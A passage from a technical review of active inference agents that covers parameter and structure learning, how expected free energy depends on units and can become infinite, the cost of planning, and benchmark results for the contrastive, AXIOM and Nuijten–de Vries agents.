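Discrete agents usually represent uncertainty about a probability with *Dirichlet counts*, which work like a tally of past observations. For each hidden state, the agent keeps a count for every possible observation. The estimated probability of an observation in that state is its count divided by the state's total, and a larger total means greater confidence. After each observation, the agent adds one count for it, divided among the hidden states in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is.

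Suppose the agent with the 60% cue starts with counts of 9 right and 1 wrong. If it learns the hidden value after each reading, its estimate of the cue's accuracy falls on average from 0.90 to 0.75 after ten readings and to 0.63 after 90. If it starts with counts of 90 and 10, the estimates after the same numbers of readings are 0.87 and 0.76, because the same wrong initial estimate has ten times the weight.

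If the agent never finds out the hidden value and takes one reading per trial, it uses its own belief to add 0.9 to the "right" count and 0.1 to the "wrong" count each time. Its estimate of the cue's accuracy stays at 0.90 while its confidence grows. No learning method could correct the error from these data, because the cue's two possible values appear equally often whatever its accuracy. Reading the cue twice in each trial would help, since the readings would disagree far more often than the agent expects.

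Learning from counts also assumes that the probabilities never change. If a motor has worked 900 times in 1,000 and its reliability then drops to 50%, the agent still estimates it at 86% after another 100 attempts.

Novelty, the expected information gain about parameters, falls as the counts grow. With two possible readings and one count for each, a single observation is expected to yield 0.19 nats. With counts of 9 and 1 the figure is 0.04, and with 90 and 10 it is about 0.005. The term therefore sends the agent where it is unsure of its model, which isn't necessarily where the model is wrong, so an agent that is confident but mistaken has little reason to investigate.

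A common approximation treats parameters as independent of states and observations in the agent's belief. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* shows that imagining an observation then can't change the belief about the parameters, so novelty, the expected information gain about them, is zero. Many agents avoid this problem by computing novelty with a separate formula. The paper's method instead gives each future step its own copy of the current parameter belief, which an imagined observation can update. The drawback is that the agent values a second visit to a place as highly as the first.

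The paper tests the method in two grid worlds where an agent must learn its model to find the safe route. The repaired agent reached the goal in every episode, while similar agents without the repair stopped improving or took the risky route. An agent that scored every plan by expected free energy behaved like the repaired one, which suggests that the novelty terms, rather than the new algorithm, account for the repaired agent's success.

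Nuijten and de Vries extend this kind of learning to continuous states. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over the last layer of weights in each network and treats the lower layers as known. When it had to swing a pendulum upright, the typical information gain after one episode was 0.038 nats in states it had visited and 0.105 nats in states it had not. By the tenth episode, it kept the pendulum upright 75% of the time. Without the information terms, it never got the pendulum upright, because no reward lay within its planning horizon and it had no incentive to leave its starting position. But the agent can't detect errors in the lower layers, because it has no uncertainty about them.

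### Learning the structure

Counts adjust the numbers in a model whose form stays fixed, while *structure learning* chooses between forms. One method, *Bayesian model reduction*, starts with a flexible model, collects data, and then tests whether a simpler version would have explained the data better. The agent can work this out from its counts without going back to the data.

For example, a flexible model might let a cue's accuracy take any value, while a simpler one fixes it at 50%. If the cue is right in 6 of 10 trials, the evidence favours the simpler model by 2.3 to 1. The two are nearly level after 60 of 100, and after 120 of 200 the evidence favours the flexible model by 4.8 to 1.

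*Active inference and artificial reasoning* adds another term to expected free energy, the expected information gain about which model is correct. In its experiment, an agent can look at only one of three coloured balls at a time and must name the correct colour. If the centre ball is red, the correct colour is that of the left ball. If it is blue, the correct colour is that of the right ball, and if it is green, the correct colour is green. The agent starts with 81 candidate rules and adopts one when the log odds in its favour reach 16 nats, or about nine million to one.

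Across 64 games, the agent needed 19.4 trials on average to find the rule. It needed 28.5 without information gain about models and parameters. Without any information gain, it failed to find the rule within 64 trials in about half the games.

In one of 64 games, the full agent adopted a wrong rule after only six trials. The paper treats this as a rare case of jumping to conclusions, but if the stated odds were accurate, such an error would occur only about once in nine million games. The calculated evidence was probably too strong, since the method only approximates inference over the candidate rules. The paper also suggests multiplying the chosen rule's counts by a large number, such as 512, to stop further exploration, but this would make an agent that had adopted a wrong rule very slow to correct it.

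The paper acknowledges that the agent already knew everything about the game except how the balls determined the feedback. Its designers also assumed that the rule had a particular form, which cut the possibilities from about 3 × 10³² to 81. If the real rule had not been among these 81, the agent could have become certain of a wrong one, as in the example of the 75% cue.

Agents can also extend a model when nothing in it fits. The maze agent of Van de Maele and colleagues can choose among its existing mappings from abstract goals to places, or create a new one. But the experimenters had already trained its map of the maze and decided which part of the model could grow.

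## Does the framework work beyond small, finite problems?

Most of the agents discussed so far had a short list of possible states and observations. With K possible outcomes, entropy lies between zero and ln K, and a computer can at least in principle list every plan. A robot that measures distances or sees through a camera has neither guarantee. Its score may be infinite or depend on the units of its sensors, and even a well-defined score may take too long to compute.

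### Scores that depend on units

The entropy of a continuous quantity is a *differential entropy*, h(p) = −∫ p(o) ln p(o) do, where p is a probability density. A density is a probability per unit of measurement, so changing the unit changes the entropy. If a distance sensor has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the entropy of the noise is 1.42 nats in centimetres, 3.72 in millimetres and −3.19 in metres. Multiplying any continuous quantity by ten adds ln 10 = 2.30 nats to its entropy.

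Ambiguity is an average of such entropies. If every plan produces the same number of readings, switching from centimetres to millimetres adds the same total to each plan, at 2.30 nats per reading, and the ranking doesn't change. But plans can differ in length, for example because the robot stops when it docks. If one plan has three more readings than another, the switch worsens the longer plan's score by 6.9 nats relative to the shorter one's.

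A nonlinear change of scale can alter the ranking of plans even if they have the same length. Suppose a robot can go to a bright room or a dim one, and its light sensor can report either the brightness or its logarithm.

| Room | Mean reading | Standard deviation | Ambiguity, raw scale | Ambiguity, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 100 | 5 | 3.03 | −1.58 |
| Dim | 10 | 2 | 2.11 | −0.17 |

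If the two rooms have equal risk, the agent prefers the dim room on the raw scale and the bright room on the log scale, although the sensor and the rooms are the same in both cases.

KL divergences don't depend on the units, because a change of scale multiplies every density at a given point by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio of two densities. Risk, information gain and the penalty in KL control are therefore the same in all units, provided that the designer converts the preference prior along with the readings. But expected free energy still depends on the scale. When it is written with risk and ambiguity, the ambiguity changes, and when it is written with information gain, the expected log preference changes by the same amount.

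One remedy for the dependence on scale is to assign a reward r to each physical outcome and score plans by −β E[r] minus the information gain, neither of which changes with the scale. The same reward corresponds to a different preference prior on each scale, but the planner doesn't need the prior. Another remedy is to measure ambiguity relative to a fixed reference density, which makes it the negative of a KL divergence. The designer then has to choose the reference density, just as the designer of a KL controller has to choose the passive dynamics.

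The robot simulated by Kouw and colleagues observes its position in two continuous coordinates. The score for each action includes the term −½ ln det Σ, where Σ describes the spread of the predicted position. Measuring both coordinates in units ten times smaller lowers this term by 4.61 nats for every action, so the robot's choice of action doesn't change. The robot's model also assumes the same sensor noise everywhere, which makes the ambiguity constant and the score equal to the risk plus a constant. If the designer described positions by distance and bearing instead, the ambiguity would vary from place to place, and the full score could lead to a different action, although the risk alone would not.

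The problem is more serious when a neural network learns the states, because their coordinates are then arbitrary. Nuijten and de Vries point out that the information an agent expects to gain about its transition model doesn't depend on these coordinates. However, their objective also rewards the entropy of the transition noise, which does depend on them. If their model allowed some states to be noisier than others, the agent's choices could depend on which coordinates the network happened to learn.

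Entropy-regularised control has the same defect when actions are continuous. An entropy bonus on motor commands depends on whether the designer measures them as voltages or as, say, the logarithm of the torque, while a KL penalty relative to a reference policy doesn't depend on that choice.

### Infinite scores

A zero in the preference prior causes more trouble when outcomes are continuous. A Gaussian prediction gives some probability to every position, so if the preferences are zero outside an acceptable range, every plan with such a prediction has infinite risk. A designer can avoid this by letting the preferences fall off gradually.

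A Gaussian preference can fall off too quickly to give a usable score when the agent's predictions have heavy tails. Kouw and colleagues' robot has an unknown level of observation noise, so its predictions follow a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The score multiplies the predicted spread by η/(η − 2), where η is the degrees of freedom and grows with the data. If η is 2 or below, every action has an infinite expected cost. The robot starts with η = 99, so the factor is only 1.02. Although the paper calls its priors weakly informative, a much vaguer prior would have given the agent no usable score at first.

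Exact predictions and exact sensors also cause problems in continuous state spaces. If a model predicts an exact position, the KL divergence from any smooth preference is infinite, so the risk term is unusable for deterministic dynamics, which are the easiest case in a finite problem. The information gained from an exact sensor is infinite too. For a state with variance 1, a reading whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 provides 2.31 nats, and one with a standard deviation of 0.01 provides 4.61. At β = 1, the agent would give up about 2.3 units of reward for each further decimal place of precision, whether or not it could use the extra precision.

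KL control has a similar problem in continuous time. Suppose a controller halves the variance of the random disturbances. In each time step, the KL divergence between the controlled Gaussian and the passive one is 0.097 nats, however short the step. The total is 97 nats per second at a thousand steps per second, and 97,000 at a million. As the steps shrink towards zero, the penalty grows without limit, so the controller can push the system but can't reduce the variance of the disturbances.

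A preference prior may also be impossible to normalise. Nuijten and de Vries give their agent the reward

r(o) = ln( 0.001 + e^(−d²/2s²) ),

where d is the distance of the observation from the goal and s is the width of the goal region. Far from the goal, r levels off at −6.9, so e^r never falls below 0.001. If observations can take any value, the total under that floor is infinite, and no constant makes it a probability distribution. The agent can still plan, because it only compares plans and the missing constant would be the same for all of them.

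However, the "risk" is then no longer a KL divergence and has no lower limit. This could change the behaviour of an agent that is rewarded for unpredictable outcomes, because a plan would score better than reaching the goal if it scattered its outcomes over a region more than 1,000 times larger than the one they would occupy at the goal. Nuijten and de Vries avoid this because the noise in their model is the same everywhere. Limiting the range of observations or using preferences that keep falling with distance would also avoid it. A uniform reference over an unlimited range of actions causes the same difficulty in entropy-regularised control, where designers can likewise limit the range or use a Gaussian reference.

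### Infinite horizons

If one plan adds 0.1 nats of risk at every step forever and another adds 0.2, both totals are infinite, so the totals can't rank them. A discount factor of 0.95 makes the totals 2 and 4 nats, and comparing the average risk per step also works. Ordinary control needs the same remedies, although discounting makes KL control's linear equation nonlinear.

An agent that scores each step separately can count the same information repeatedly, as in the T-maze, a problem that doesn't arise with rewards. Nuijten and colleagues' message-passing scheme does this too, because it holds the agent's beliefs about its parameters fixed during planning. In RockSample, the agent's total uncertainty about the three rocks is ln 8 = 2.08 nats, and checking one from its own location gains 0.69 nats. A plan that checks the same rock four times gets credit for 2.77 nats, more than there is to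 learn about all three rocks.

Without discounting, this credit grows without limit over an infinite horizon, and even with a discount factor of 0.95 it reaches 13.9 nats. An agent that replans after the first check will find that it has nothing more to learn about the rock, but it has already used the inflated total to make its first choice. Joint scoring would cap the total at the agent's initial uncertainty.

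### An optimisation that may not settle

The scheme of Nuijten and colleagues has to minimise an objective in which some entropies count positively and others negatively. To handle them, it uses the identity

H(q(y | x)) = min over r of E[ −ln r(y | x) ],

where r is an auxiliary distribution and the minimum is at r = q. An entropy with a plus sign therefore becomes another minimisation. An entropy with a minus sign becomes a maximisation. The full objective needs four auxiliary distributions, two of each kind, so the algorithm has to look for a saddle point.

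Convergence is harder to guarantee when some updates minimise a quantity and others maximise it. If every update lowers the same quantity, and that quantity has a lower limit, its value must eventually settle. With a mixture of minimising and maximising, the updates can circle the solution or move away from it. For example, minimising xy over x while maximising it over y has the solution x = y = 0. If the variables start at (1, 0) and both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, their distance from the solution grows by 0.5% at each step.

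Nuijten and colleagues slow the updates by *damping*. Each new auxiliary distribution is a weighted geometric average of the previous one and the one given by the update equations. They chose the weight separately for each method and environment after trying several values. With these weights, the free energy typically stopped changing within 150 iterations. They have no proof that it will do so in a new environment, and even if it does, the algorithm may not have found the best policy.

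When the graph has loops, ordinary belief propagation has no general guarantee either, as the block-stacking experiments showed. But for a finite MDP with discounting, KL-regularised control can more safely iterate the soft Bellman equation. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor. At a factor of 0.95, 90 rounds reduce any initial error to less than 1% of its original size, with nothing to tune.

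### The cost of planning

With four actions to choose from at each step, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible plans over ten steps and about a million times as many over twenty. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) says that the burden of estimating expected free energy over several steps has limited many demonstrations to discrete settings or short horizons. Most remedies change either the search over plans or the objective.

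*Tree search* builds possible futures one step at a time and mostly explores the promising ones. Sophisticated inference uses it to let the agent respond to later observations, but those observations make the tree wider. With four actions and three possible observations at each step, ten steps give 12¹⁰ branches, or about 62 billion. The search has to skip most of them, so it can miss a plan that looks poor until its last step.

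*Dynamic programming*, the method behind backward induction, stores one value for each combination of state, action and time. For 100 states, four actions and ten steps, that is 4,000 values. Nuijten and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Aswin Paul and colleagues that uses this principle to compute expected free energy recursively. The saving depends on the score being a function of the state. Information gain depends on what the agent believes when it reaches a state, so a table over states can't represent it exactly. A table over beliefs could, but it would need infinitely many entries because beliefs vary continuously.

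*Factorised inference* divides the agent's belief about the future into overlapping pieces, one for each time step, and passes messages between them, so the work in each round grows in proportion to the horizon. Nuijten and colleagues used this factorisation for the grid world with a key and a locked door, which they describe as out of reach for existing tabular methods. The agent loses any information found only in whole trajectories. Nuijten and de Vries trace the repeated counting of information to this kind of factorisation, and expect an agent without it to explore more efficiently.

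Continuous observations require further approximations. When Kouw and colleagues extended their robot's horizon beyond one step, exact predictions became difficult to calculate because the model's uncertain coefficients multiply one another. Their planner therefore predicts each position from only the mean of the one before, so uncertainty doesn't carry over between positions. A backward pass turns the final goal into an intermediate goal for each earlier step. The robot then solves a series of one-step problems, and the experiment used a horizon of three steps.

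The agent of Nuijten and de Vries avoids listing plans by adjusting a single one. It simulates 16 trajectories of 40 steps through its neural model, calculates how small changes to its actions would affect the score, and adjusts them to improve it. Its actions can also depend on the simulated state, so it isn't limited to a fixed sequence. This search is local, so it may settle on a plan that is better only than similar plans. To reduce this risk, the agent also optimises a fresh plan at every step, but the fresh plan was better in at most 3% of the comparisons.

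### Neural planners and contrastive goals

A neural network can *amortise* planning by doing most of the optimisation during training, so that choosing an action later takes a single pass through the network. Usually one network chooses the action and a second predicts the expected free energy that will follow. The agent then no longer plans afresh for each situation. This is a problem for information gain, which falls as the agent learns, because a network trained when a room was unfamiliar will keep sending the agent there until further training corrects it.

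Several early neural agents left the information terms out. *Contrastive Active Inference* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt, 2021) also changed how an agent compares images with its goal. The usual objective requires the agent to predict every pixel of a future image, including irrelevant ones. Pixel similarity is also a poor measure of progress, because an agent in front of a closed door sees nothing like the room behind it, although the room is one action away.

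Their agent learns a function f(o, s) that is high when an image and a state belong together and low for mismatched pairs. It can then compare a predicted state directly with a picture of the goal, without drawing the predicted image. They also assume that the agent can't change the world's dynamics, which removes one KL term. This leaves

−E[ f(õ, s) − ln (average of e^(f(o′, s)) over other images o′) ] − H(a | s),

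where õ is the goal image and the last term is the entropy of the actions. The agent no longer gains anything from learning about hidden states. Its objective is maximum entropy reinforcement learning, with similarity to the goal as a learned reward.

The part of the model that compares images and states needed 13.8 times fewer arithmetic operations than a version that reconstructs images. Training the full agent took about a quarter as long as training an active inference agent with reconstruction, and 16% less time than training Dreamer, a reinforcement learning agent with a learned world model.

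When a two-jointed arm had to reach a target, the contrastive agent learned faster than Dreamer, and the reconstructing active inference agent failed in every run. When Mazzaglia and colleagues added moving video backgrounds, Dreamer failed because its model used its capacity to represent the background. The contrastive agent succeeded, but so did a version of Dreamer with the same contrastive model and an ordinary reward, so the improvement came from the way the model represented images. On an 8 × 8 grid, the contrastive agent reached the goal about twice as consistently as the reconstructing one, but did not quite match either version of Dreamer.

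Mazzaglia and colleagues warn that an agent that has never seen its goal may settle for the most similar state it has seen. They propose collecting data with a separate exploration method, which would restore some of the exploration that the objective leaves out.

### Simple games in 10,000 steps

*AXIOM*, from the company VERSES and three universities, describes an agent that learns simple video games from their pixels without using neural networks. Its world model has four parts. The first groups pixels into objects, and the second sorts the objects by colour and shape, so that what the agent learns about one ball applies to the next. The third describes motion with a set of linear rules, for patterns such as falling or bouncing. The fourth predicts which rule will apply and what reward will follow, based on the object, its nearest neighbour and the agent's action. Each part can add components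 during play, and the agent regularly merges those in the fourth part that it no longer needs to keep separate.

The researchers tested it on ten games they designed, with plain coloured shapes and a budget of 10,000 steps per game. They compared it with BBF, which learns the value of actions without a world model, and with DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs, with a row of totals added here.

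| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain | AXIOM without merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 | −87 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 | −34 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 | −67 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 | 165 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 | 141 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 | 45 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 | 48 |
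| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 | 197 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 | −45 |
| Total | 712 | 15 | 21 | 849 | 371 |

AXIOM learned much faster than both baselines, BBF and DreamerV3, in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. The paper says that it did at least as well as both in every game, but its averages in Cross and Drive are lower than theirs. With more steps, the baselines also improved in the games where they had looked no better than random. The results therefore show how quickly the agents learn, but not which would eventually play best.

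The ablations suggest that the world model is responsible for AXIOM's lead. Without information gain, the agent simply plans for reward in the same model, and its average was higher in eight of the ten games. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but those in Cross and Drive are not. The paper explains that seeking information can lead the agent into informative states with negative rewards. Information gain did help in Bounce. (The printed formula subtracts the information gain where it should add it, but the text describes the term as encouraging exploration.)

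Merging matters much more. Without it, the total fell by almost half, mainly because of Gold and Hunt, where the agent has to apply what it learned in one part of the screen to the rest. Telling the agent how close two objects must be to affect each other, using a distance tuned for each game, raised the total to 935.

The agent thus benefits from assumptions that fit these games. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) lists them as discrete objects, sparse interactions and locally linear motion, and notes that arcade games have these properties. The developers acknowledge that they built these assumptions into the agent, and say it would have to find such structure for itself in more complex games such as Minecraft.

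AXIOM has 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model takes 18 milliseconds per step on one graphics processor, compared with 221 for DreamerV3 and 135 for BBF. Planning takes another 252 milliseconds per step with 64 simulated plans, or 534 with 512. At these speeds, the 10,000 steps take between 45 and 92 minutes, and planning accounts for more than 90% of that time.

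### Continuous control from scratch

In November 2026, Nuijten and de Vries reported stronger evidence for the information terms. Their agent had to learn four standard control tasks with no prior data. It received a constant low reward except near the goal, and had ten episodes, or 3,000 to 5,000 steps. One of the tasks, the acrobot, is a two-part pendulum that must swing its tip above a line. The strongest baseline was PETS, a method that plans with five neural networks, with an added bonus for exploring where those networks disagree. The table shows how much of the tenth episode each agent spent in the goal region, averaged over ten runs.

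| Task | Active inference | Without information terms | PETS | PETS with bonus | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 32% |
| Acrobot | 21% | 0% | 3% | 13% | 3% |
| Cart-pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 42% | 5% |

Two other reinforcement learning methods, MBPO and SAC, reached at most 30% and 8% respectively. The agents in the first two columns use the same world model and planner, so the difference between their results comes from the information terms. On three tasks the agent needs these terms, because without them it has no incentive to leave its starting point. On the acrobot, the agent without them had visited 0.2% of the possible states by the tenth episode, compared with 17% for the full agent.

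On the cart-pole, random movement often swings the light pole upright, so the agent finds the goal without looking for it and the information terms add nothing. Without those terms, the agent still spends more than twice as much time at the goal as PETS, which does not seek information either, so the advantage must come from the world model and the planner. They probably also account for some of the agent's lead on the pendulum over PETS with the bonus.

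The mountain-car percentages are a poor measure of control. In this version of the task, a car that passes the hilltop stays at the edge of the track unless it drives back, so even random actions score 32%. Nuijten and de Vries had planned to count successful runs, but changed the measure after seeing that random actions usually counted as a success on the acrobot. By the original measure, with ten more runs, their agent succeeded on the mountain car in 20 of 20 runs, and PETS with the bonus succeeded in 10 of 20. On the acrobot, the counts were 20 and 18, too close to establish a difference.

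On the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, where the reward increased steadily towards the goal, the agent without information terms succeeded in every run, the full agent in 19 of 20, and PETS in 13 of 20. The information terms thus help when rewards are rare and hard to reach by chance. Tschantz and colleagues found the same in 2020 with a related objective.

These experiments are evidence that seeking information helps, but not that expected free energy is better than other ways of seeking it. The scale of the preferences again determines how heavily information is weighted, so Nuijten and de Vries's objective amounts to a reward plus an exploration bonus weighted by a temperature τ (the inverse of β). They used τ = 1 for all four tasks, whereas PETS needed bonus weights of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0 for the tasks in the order the table lists them.

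On the three tasks tested with different values of τ, every run succeeded for τ from 0.1 to 1. At τ = 10, only four of six runs succeeded on the pendulum and two of six on the cart-pole, because some agents kept exploring when they should have held their position. The comparison with PETS is indirect, since the two agents differ in more than the bonus.

The observations in these tasks contain only two to six numbers. Nuijten and de Vries call their results a proof of concept rather than a demonstration of a method that scales. The agent retrains its networks on all its data every 100 steps, so a surprising observation can't change its model until the next retraining. Nuijten and de Vries also tried stacking such agents in a hierarchy so that the upper levels could set distant goals, but in preliminary tests a third level failed to learn within 100 episodes.

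They expect the right τ to change on larger problems too, because information gain grows with the number of dimensions and the preference doesn't. With a three-dimensional model of the pendulum, the agent typically expected to gain 0.105 nats in unvisited states. If each dimension contributed as much in a 300-dimensional model, the gain would be 10.5 nats, which exceeds the 6.9-nat preference for the goal over everywhere else. At the same τ, such an agent could prefer an unfamiliar state to its goal.
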